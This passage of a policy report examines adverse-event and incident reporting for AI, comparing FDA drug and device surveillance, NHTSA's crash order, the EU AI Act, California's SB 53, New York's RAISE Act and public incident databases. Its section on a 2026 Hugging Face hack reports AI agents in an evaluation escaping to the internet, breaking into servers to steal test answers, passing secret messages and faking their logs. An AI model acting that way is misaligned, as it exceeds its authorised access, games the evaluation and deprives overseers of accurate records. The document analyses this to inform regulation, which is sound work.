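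PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (20/200) / (200/19,800) ≈ 9.9

Liver injury accounts for 10% of the reports about the painkiller and about 1% of the reports about everything else. A common rule of thumb treats a drug-event pair as a signal if it has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the table departs from what would be expected if the drug and the event were unrelated. Here it is about 147, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 6.4 to 15.3, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

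A ratio of 9.9 does not mean that the painkiller makes liver injury 9.9 times as likely, because the formula leaves out the number of people who took the drug. The ratio would be the same whether the 20 reports came from 2,000 patients or 20 million. A drug that doubled the risk of every kind of event would have a ratio of about 1, because its mix of reports would look like that of other drugs.

Most reactions also never reach the database. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared the reactions found by intensive monitoring with those that people reported. The median estimate was that 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Applied to the painkiller, that range makes a large difference:

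| Share unreported | Actual cases behind 20 reports |
|---|---|
| 82% | 111 |
| 94% | 333 |
| 98% | 1,000 |

Under-reporting is only a little lower for serious reactions, with a median of 85% in studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that in Canada, only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away, reached the national reporting programme.

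Under-reporting alone does not necessarily distort the ratio. If 94% of all events went unreported, all four numbers in the table would shrink by the same proportion and the ratio would stay at 9.9. The ratio is distorted when people become more willing to report one product or one kind of harm. If a news story about the painkiller prompted 20 more of its users to report liver injuries, the ratio would jump to 18 even though the drug had not changed. If the story were about a rival drug and prompted 1,000 reports of liver injury from that drug's users, the painkiller's ratio would fall to 1.7 and the signal would disappear.

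The patients' existing health may also be the cause. Doctors might prefer the new painkiller for people with weak livers because they believe it is gentler, and those patients would have more liver injuries whatever they took.

### Asking the health records directly

The FDA has another system, Sentinel, that supplies the missing denominator. In 2007 Congress told the agency to build a system to search health records for safety problems, and the full version began operating in 2016. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but arrange them in a common format. The FDA sends them a program, which they run on their own computers, and they return the results without the underlying records.

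For the painkiller, the program could count how many people who started taking it went to hospital with a liver injury within 90 days, and do the same for similar patients who started an older drug. This would not depend on anyone suspecting the drug or filling in a form. If the rates were 50 per 100,000 for the new drug and 10 per 100,000 for the old one, the FDA could estimate that the risk was five times as high with the new drug, or 40 extra cases per 100,000 people.

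Investigators still have to decide which outcome to look for, and they often get the idea from reports. They also need records that show who was exposed. Insurance records show prescriptions because somebody paid for them, but a bill for a chest scan rarely shows which software or version read the scan. If hospitals recorded the software and version, investigators could study AI tools much as they study drugs.

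### What device reports have shown about AI

The FDA's device database, MAUDE, has collected reports on AI products for years, so researchers can see how well adverse event reporting works for these products. In 2024, Handley and colleagues published a review of 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that 108 reports (about 25%) described events possibly related to the AI, and that another 148 (about 35%) contained too little information to tell.

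In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched 823 AI devices to 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Babic and colleagues attribute over 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but that is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which the four largest product groups account for 82%.

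They don't conclude that the two products are bad. The makers may sell more of them or report problems more carefully. At the other extreme, a platform that relays patients' heart rates to clinicians had only two reports, but in both cases it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports for just 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. The other devices may be safe or hardly used, or nobody may have reported their faults.

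Many of the reports also lack basic facts:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73%* | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

*The counts that Babic and colleagues give for this item, 610 of 943, would make it 65%.

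The first row probably reveals little about AI, because the location box is in a part of the form meant for hospitals and importers, and manufacturers file nearly all the reports. The other gaps matter more, since an investigator who doesn't know who was using a model, or when, can't tell which change or which group of patients to look at.

A report's event type can also mislead, because it reveals little about what went wrong. Only two of the 943 reports were classed as deaths. Both involved users of the glucose monitor, and the written accounts indicate that the device was not to blame in either case. Another report was filed as an injury because heart-scan software appeared to have missed a patient's disease, but the manufacturer's investigation found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an earlier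 study of 266 events in which 82% involved problems with acquiring the data that the AI needed. Only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm. Problems with how people used the devices made up a larger share of the events that harmed patients.

The most serious limitation is that reports of individual cases can't reveal some faults, even if every form is complete. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong, but a healthy patient with an 80% score is not evidence of a malfunction, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. The fault appears only when somebody compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes, as the hospital did with its readmission model. Drift and unequal error rates also can't be detected from individual cases, and the FDA's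 forms have no suitable place to report them.

Babic and colleagues therefore suggest that manufacturers report quarterly on significant changes to the training data or conditions of use, and test whether the device treats similar patients alike. That is closer to continuous monitoring than to incident reporting. The FDA has shown interest in this approach, and in September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which data to collect and what should trigger a closer look.

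### The surgical navigation case

The Reuters investigation shows how hard it is to interpret a rise in reports. TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received eight reports about it, including one of an injury. In 2021 its maker added machine learning. By November 2025 the FDA had received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

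That is a rise from fewer than three reports a year to about 25, but Reuters does not give the number of operations. If surgeons were using the system nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation would not have changed. Lawsuits by the two stroke patients may have made other people more likely to report. The same surgeon operated on both patients, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the software from that of the surgeon. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, told Reuters there was no credible evidence of a causal connection between the AI and the injuries.

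The reports are a good reason to investigate, though they can't settle the matter. An investigator would want the number of operations before and after the update, the software's logs, and the results of similar operations with other navigation systems. Surgeons and the manufacturer could supply much of this, but the FDA needs people who know what to ask for. Reuters found that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's main unit for testing such devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025.

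Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 across all AI devices on the FDA's list. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen reports contained claims that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one. Outsiders can't check that conclusion without access to the recordings.

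### Applying the model to chatbots

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend adverse event reporting for general-purpose AI in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested. They favour combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. Several legislatures have since passed laws that require reporting. But the FDA's system depends on features of medicine that chatbots lack.

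A doctor who prescribes a drug knows the patient is taking it, often sees the patient again and has the training to suspect a reaction. Someone who combines two medicines on a chatbot's advice may end up in an emergency department where nobody asks about the chatbot. Most adverse drug reactions go unreported even with trained observers, and a scheme that relied on chatbot users would probably miss more.

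Chatbots also have no fixed purpose. The FDA authorises a device for a stated use, and a malfunction is a failure to perform as intended. A chatbot's provider can always say that it never intended the product to give medical advice. An AI scheme would therefore have to define events by their outcome, such as a death, a serious injury or a large financial loss. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms, because broad rules have filled other reporting systems with uninformative reports. They also hope that reporting will reveal harms nobody foresaw. A rule can do both if it defines the outcome narrowly but leaves the cause open. For example, a duty to report any hospital admission to which a chatbot may have contributed would cover a delusional breakdown, even if the rule's drafters had not foreseen that a chatbot could encourage one.

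A third difficulty is identifying the product a report is about. A device report can give a model and lot number, and every device in the lot should be much the same. A chatbot's answer depends on the model version, the hidden instructions, the tools it can use and what it remembers about the user. As Facchini's audit showed, a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. The user can't see any of this, so a useful report would need the exact time or a conversation number, and the provider would have to keep records of what was running then.

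AI has an advantage over medicine because providers can count how often people use their products. Suppose two versions of a chatbot each receive 40 reports of dangerous medical advice, but one has handled 20 million health conversations and the other five million. The rates are two and eight reports per million conversations. People might still report one version more readily than the other, but this comparison is much better than any the FDA could make with TruDi. A reporting law would have to require providers to disclose these counts, since nobody else has them.

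The duty to handle complaints would also transfer well, and might have given the mother in Utah a way to reach OpenAI. The FDA requires device makers to have a procedure for receiving and assessing complaints. It defines a complaint as any written, electronic or oral claim that a device is deficient in safety or performance, among other things. For a chatbot, a literal reading of that definition might cover every message in which a user typed "that's wrong". If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users complained each week, OpenAI would have to assess about 47 million complaints a year, roughly eight times the number of reports the FDA receives about all its products. Software would have to do most of the sorting, and like any classifier, it could raise false alarms and miss real cases.

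Someone then has to act on the reports. The FDA can regulate the products it receives reports about, but no single US agency can regulate everything a chatbot does. Bommasani and colleagues propose sharing reports with whichever agency has authority over the harm, and using existing laws where possible. That is sensible, but reports could easily go to the wrong agency. New York's helpline misdirected most test complaints about hiring tools, and complaints about a chatbot could fall to dozens of agencies. The system would also be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running the US government's mandatory reporting of cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger.

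Bommasani and colleagues suggest several ways to encourage companies to report. One model is aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator, so people can describe their mistakes without reporting themselves directly to the body that could punish them. They also raise the possibility of exempting developers from mandatory reporting if they test a model sufficiently before release and publish a summary of the results. This exemption seems unwise, because reports are most valuable for harms that testing missed, and the FDA's experience with summary reporting suggests that exemptions can easily be hidden and can be hard to end.

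## Legal duties to report AI incidents

In June 2021 the US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered car makers and robotaxi companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws for other kinds of AI. Two of the five duties below have not yet taken effect.

| Duty | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
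|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order, as amended in June 2025 | Car makers and operators named in the order | A crash above a set level of harm, with an automated system on in the 30 seconds before it | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for minor crashes of self-driving vehicles | NHTSA |
| EU, high-risk systems (stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027) | Providers | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
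| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk (since August 2025) | Providers | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority |
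| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Department of Financial Services |

### Crashes of automated cars

NHTSA's order covers driver assistance and automated driving systems. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, drives without needing anyone to watch. With either technology, a crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it switched itself off a second before the collision and whether or not it caused the crash.

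For driver assistance, the order covers only serious crashes, meaning those in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving, it also covers minor collisions. The 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash. It also dropped driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle needed towing, and minor self-driving crashes with damage below $1,000. These changes saved companies some work, but report counts from before and after the amendment are no longer directly comparable. A fall after June 2025 could come from the new thresholds even if the cars were no safer.

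NHTSA published its first totals in June 2022, covering about ten months. Companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, including 273 (70%) from Tesla, 90 from Honda and 10 from Subaru. They had also reported 130 crashes involving automated driving systems, including 62 from Waymo. Many news stories led with Tesla's share of the driver-assistance crashes.

NHTSA warned against comparing companies on these figures, because the order doesn't require them to report miles driven. Suppose one company's cars crash 50 times in 100 million miles and another's crash 10 times in five million. The first company files five times as many reports, but the second company's cars crash four times as often per mile. To compare driver-assistance systems, an analyst would need to know how many miles were driven with the system on and on what kinds of road, since people use these systems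 mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer.

Companies also differ in how they find out about crashes. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it reported that Tesla didn't know about some crashes involving the system, including severe ones. This was because Tesla's cars send crash data over the mobile network mainly when an airbag or similar device has fired, and only if there is a signal and the antenna has survived. Airbags go off in only about 18% of the crashes that US police record. Many other makers' cars send much less data, so those makers may learn of a crash only when an owner complains. Honda said its early reports relied on customers' unverified statements that the system had been on.

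The order requires companies to report the crashes they know about, but it doesn't require them to build cars that automatically send them crash data. As a result, a company looks worse if it detects more of its crashes. If two makers each have 1,000 reportable crashes, and one detects 90% of them while the other learns of only 20%, the first will file 900 reports and the second 200.

Even so, the reports have been useful for finding faults. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas because of four crash reports. In each case the car had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility while it was using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Four reports are too few to estimate a crash rate, but their similarity suggested a specific fault to look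 for.

Investigators also used owners' complaints, which can describe events that the order leaves out. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating sudden braking in about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Braking hard for no reason on a motorway is dangerous, but there is no crash to report unless the car is hit. In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation into whether Full Self-Driving broke traffic laws. It had six crash reports under the order, 18 complaints and one media report about how the system behaved at red lights. The crash reports showed that the problem could injure people, and the complaints suggested that it happened more often than the crash reports alone indicated.

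### The European Union: monitoring first, then reporting

The AI Act tries to prevent companies from missing incidents because they don't look for them. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on its performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Deployers must separately monitor the system and tell the provider about serious incidents. A provider that never calculated its hiring tool's shortlisting ratio would have no incident to report under Article 73, but it could be in breach of Article 72.

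Suppose the hiring vendor discovers through monitoring on 1 August that the July update is unlawfully rejecting women. A breach of equality law can count as a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the vendor to report as soon as it has established that its tool caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, the breach, and by 16 August at the latest. If an employer notices first, the time limit can run from the day the employer became aware, so the vendor needs its customers to tell it quickly. The vendor may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

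The vendor then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule matters for software because vendors naturally respond to a bad update by replacing it, and the evidence may disappear with the old version. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and national authorities must immediately notify the European Commission of every serious incident.

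None of this binds the hiring vendor yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved them to 2 December 2027. The Act also required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft for consultation until September 2025. The draft gives "indirectly" a broad meaning. For example, if software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading to choose the wrong treatment, the software has indirectly caused the harm.

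For the most capable general-purpose models, the duty already applies. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk, a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The article sets no number of days. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, fills the gap:

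| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories also promise an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance by other adequate means (METR, 2026). The legal duty is therefore the same for everyone, but the specific deadlines bind only the code's signatories.

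### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or started to. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
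2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

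California's reporting threshold is much higher than the EU's. If a chatbot persuaded someone to stop taking essential medicine and that person died, the death would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California, because it fits none of the four categories. In the EU, a single death could be a serious incident if a model contributed to it. The gap widened during negotiations, according to the committee's analysis. Legislators narrowed some categories to events that result in actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns.

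The duties on the state are light. According to the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Reports are exempt from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

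That yearly report will be the first official account of how the law is being used. At a hearing in August 2026, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An absence of reports could mean either that nothing reportable had happened or that companies had not reported incidents. The same doubt surrounds New York City's two complaints about hiring tools.

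Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office could therefore know that a company considered a failure possible without being told when a milder version of it occurred.

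New York's law is similar to California's but has a shorter deadline. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. New York's regulator can also write detailed rules, while California relies on recommendations to the legislature, and repeat violations in New York can cost $3 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 uses a similar definition of an incident and is administered by the state's emergency management agency, according to the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Developers there will also face a yearly independent audit in addition to the continuing duty to report.

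Congress has not passed a national equivalent. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full name includes "reporting", on 23 July 2026 (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The three states have prepared for a federal law by letting developers meet certain state duties through compliance with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California, the emergency office must first designate the federal standard, which has to be at least about as strict as the state's. Companies could then avoid filing the same incident several times, but California might no longer receive reports directly if the federal standard did not require companies to send them to the state.

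### The Hugging Face hack

These laws faced their first big test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents exploited a software flaw during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and reached the internet without authorisation. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, essentially to steal the answers to the evaluation. Mission Local, citing an independent report by METR, says that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

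California officials said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The first three categories clearly did not apply, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. It is less clear whether the fourth did. The agents falsified records that OpenAI might have used to monitor them, and the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, while this one was meant to test hacking skills. But the state would also have had to find that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law provides no way to measure that. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every cyberattack or breach at an AI company.

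LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, both to the public and to the EU's AI Office. But the Act may not have required a report. Its definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm, disrupted infrastructure or breached rights, and stolen test answers do not obviously fit. The code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, but the code is voluntary. A company less willing to attract attention might have argued that it had nothing to report under either.

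The hack changed some positions. OpenAI had opposed California's first attempt at such a law, which the governor vetoed in 2024. In August 2026 it asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposed trigger is conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" means the trigger would also cover failed attempts. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for expanded incident reporting, mandatory safety standards, and outside checks during training, development and deployment. These are proposals, and SB 53's existing thresholds still apply.

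Amending the thresholds would still leave out some people who have relevant evidence. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that computing power is a poor test of whether an AI system needs oversight, and that its autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it matter more. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model may never learn of an attack, because it receives no logs. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, including companies that build products on other companies' models. This would be closer to the AI Act, which also gives deployers duties, but it would bring in thousands of firms with little experience investigating AI failures.

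### Only harm, or near misses too?

In other industries, most incidents do no damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. It cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If a law requires reports only after death or injury, regulators therefore miss most of the available evidence and may learn of a fault only after it has killed someone. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) recommends making near misses reportable, including those during training, evaluation and internal use.

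The main objection to requiring near-miss reports is their volume. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day and its monitors stop one in a thousand for a possibly unauthorised action. If each stop counted as a near miss, the developer would file 10,000 reports a day, almost twice as many as the FDA receives about medical devices. Most would be false alarms. Wei and Heim warn against setting thresholds so low that reports of doubtful value overwhelm the people reading them.

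A workable rule would list a few serious events and require a report even if nobody was hurt. An agent entering another organisation's systems without permission is a good candidate, since it is rare enough to report and fairly easy to recognise. Less clear-cut near misses could go to a voluntary scheme, as they do in most industries. Wei and Heim find broad agreement that companies and workers who report their own near misses shouldn't be punished for doing so.

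### How sure a company must be of the cause

Under NHTSA's order, the duty to report a crash does not depend on what caused it. This produces some irrelevant reports, such as when a human driver runs into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light, but it leaves companies little room to argue that a crash is exempt. The AI Act requires a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, though for a death suspicion is enough. This requirement excludes coincidental incidents, but the first judgement about cause falls to the company, which has the most to lose from a report.

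The crash order can rely on timing alone because few cars crash and a computer records whether the system was on. The same rule would fail for chatbots. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users went to hospital in a given week for unrelated reasons, it would produce 900,000 reports. Chatbot reporting needs some evidence of a connection, such as a doctor's note or a conversation in which the chatbot advised the user to do what injured them. Requiring proof would be too strict, since proof often depends on an investigation that nobody starts without a report. A standard of reasonable suspicion, with permission to correct the report later, seems the best compromise. Both the AI Act and SB 53 already allow corrections or additions.

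Companies can exploit vague wording in reporting rules. Wei and Heim describe how some car makers, when NHTSA's rules on handing over documents about safety defects were unclear, denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied. Wei and Heim also cite Kesari's study of data-breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies didn't report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Developers could make similar arguments under SB 53's exception for evaluations, because they can describe almost anything they do with an unreleased model as a test.

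### Secrecy and publication

Companies have reasonable grounds for wanting incident reports kept confidential. A report may describe a weakness that other people could exploit before anyone fixes it, and it may show competitors how a model works. A company that expects the press to quote its report will also have lawyers write it. Confidentiality has worked well in US aviation, where NASA's voluntary scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975, some with safety information unavailable elsewhere. NASA removes names from the reports, and with certain exceptions the regulator can't use them to punish people.

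Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would respond the same way. The US railway regulator copied the aviation scheme, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, but most employees of AI developers have no union. AI products also cause harm in many industries.

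Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the regulator. NHTSA publishes its crash data, so journalists and researchers can look for patterns the agency has missed. But it has let companies withhold the software version, the written account of the crash and whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for. Tesla has routinely done so, making it very hard for outsiders to tell whether an update made its cars safer. Under SB 53 the public will see even less, because the state will publish only combined figures. With a handful of frontier developers and perhaps two or three incidents a year, the state may struggle to describe any incident usefully without revealing which developer was involved.

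*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the general approach behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about those practices, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. The evidence can then guide later laws. The report also says California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face hack shows why this is needed, because the law is mainly meant to produce evidence but required none about the most important incident of its first year.

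Verifying reports also requires someone to investigate. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the three state laws require reports but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. After the hack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine the incident. Their review covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or the quality of its response. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation either. It recommends one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, along with rules on which data developers must preserve.

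As a compromise between publishing incident reports in full and keeping them confidential, regulators could share full reports with each other and with developers who might have the same fault, then publish a shorter version once the fault is fixed. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also favours getting timely information to the people who can act on it. Sharing reports among insiders would help them fix faults, but outsiders would still need a later public version to judge whether they did.

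### Protection for reporting, penalties for silence

A company that reports an incident may be giving evidence to people who later sue it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, would therefore protect companies from liability arising from their participation, but punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI also wants to pilot such safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's law gives some companies and people an incentive to avoid reporting. They suggest making reports cheaper to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

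Legal protection for companies that report incidents could also excuse the conduct that caused the harm. A company that ignored its own engineers' warnings shouldn't escape a lawsuit by reporting the incident. A narrower safe harbour would stop the people suing it from using the report itself as evidence, but still let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Victims would lose little, and the company would have less reason to hide the incident.

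Some evidence supports penalties. Kesari found that mandatory reporting of cyber incidents to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. But a penalty has to be large enough to deter companies. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer earning over $500 million. If that developer expected a one in ten chance of getting caught, the expected penalty for hiding an incident would be at most $100,000, probably much less than the cost of the bad publicity.

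Some companies have filed incomplete or late reports under NHTSA's crash-reporting order. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time but left out the dragging, the detail that revealed most about how its software behaved. It later agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million, and to pay a further $500,000 to settle a criminal case over the false report. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had filed many reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

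Wei and Heim conclude that one reporting system can rarely be used both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people won't volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. Regulators may need a mandatory channel for serious harm and a separate, protected one for everything else, preferably run by a body with no power to punish. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would add a third channel for the public and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. The public channel would need to be easy to find. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a government agency.

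## Public databases of AI incidents

Apart from reports of car crashes, most of the incident reports that these laws require will stay with regulators. Everyone else has to rely mainly on public databases, which people and software compile largely from news stories. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative; the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM); and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. A fourth, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, reclassifies the AIID's records.

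| Database | What goes in | How reports become one incident | How it classifies harm | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Editors add a report to an existing incident or open a new one | Several outside schemes, some covering only part of the records | 1,460 incidents (spring 2026) |
| AIM | An automated feed of world news | Software finds similar events and a language model decides which to merge | A language model fills in the type and severity of harm | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (spring 2026) |
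| AIAAIC | Public submissions and media reports | Editors review each submission before publishing it | Its own list of harms | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) |
| MIT tracker | The AIID's records | It keeps the AIID's grouping | A language model scores ten types of harm from 1 to 5 | 1,600 incidents (November 2026) |

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for the AIID and the AIM. The AIAAIC figure comes from *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) and is over two years old, so that database is probably much larger now.

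### How a news story becomes an incident

The AIID's editors treat each report as evidence of an incident, which is the event itself. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later investigates, editors file its notice under the same incident as the first news story. Before opening a new incident, they check that a specific event took place, that it harmed or nearly harmed someone, and that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

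Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, a robot moving dangerously qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if it detects its own fault and shuts down. Hazards that have not yet led to an event go into a separate category called "issues".

The AIM automates nearly all of this. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. In the version the OECD describes, the process then runs as follows:

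1. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could.
2. The models classify the individual articles too, and the majority can overrule the first label. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
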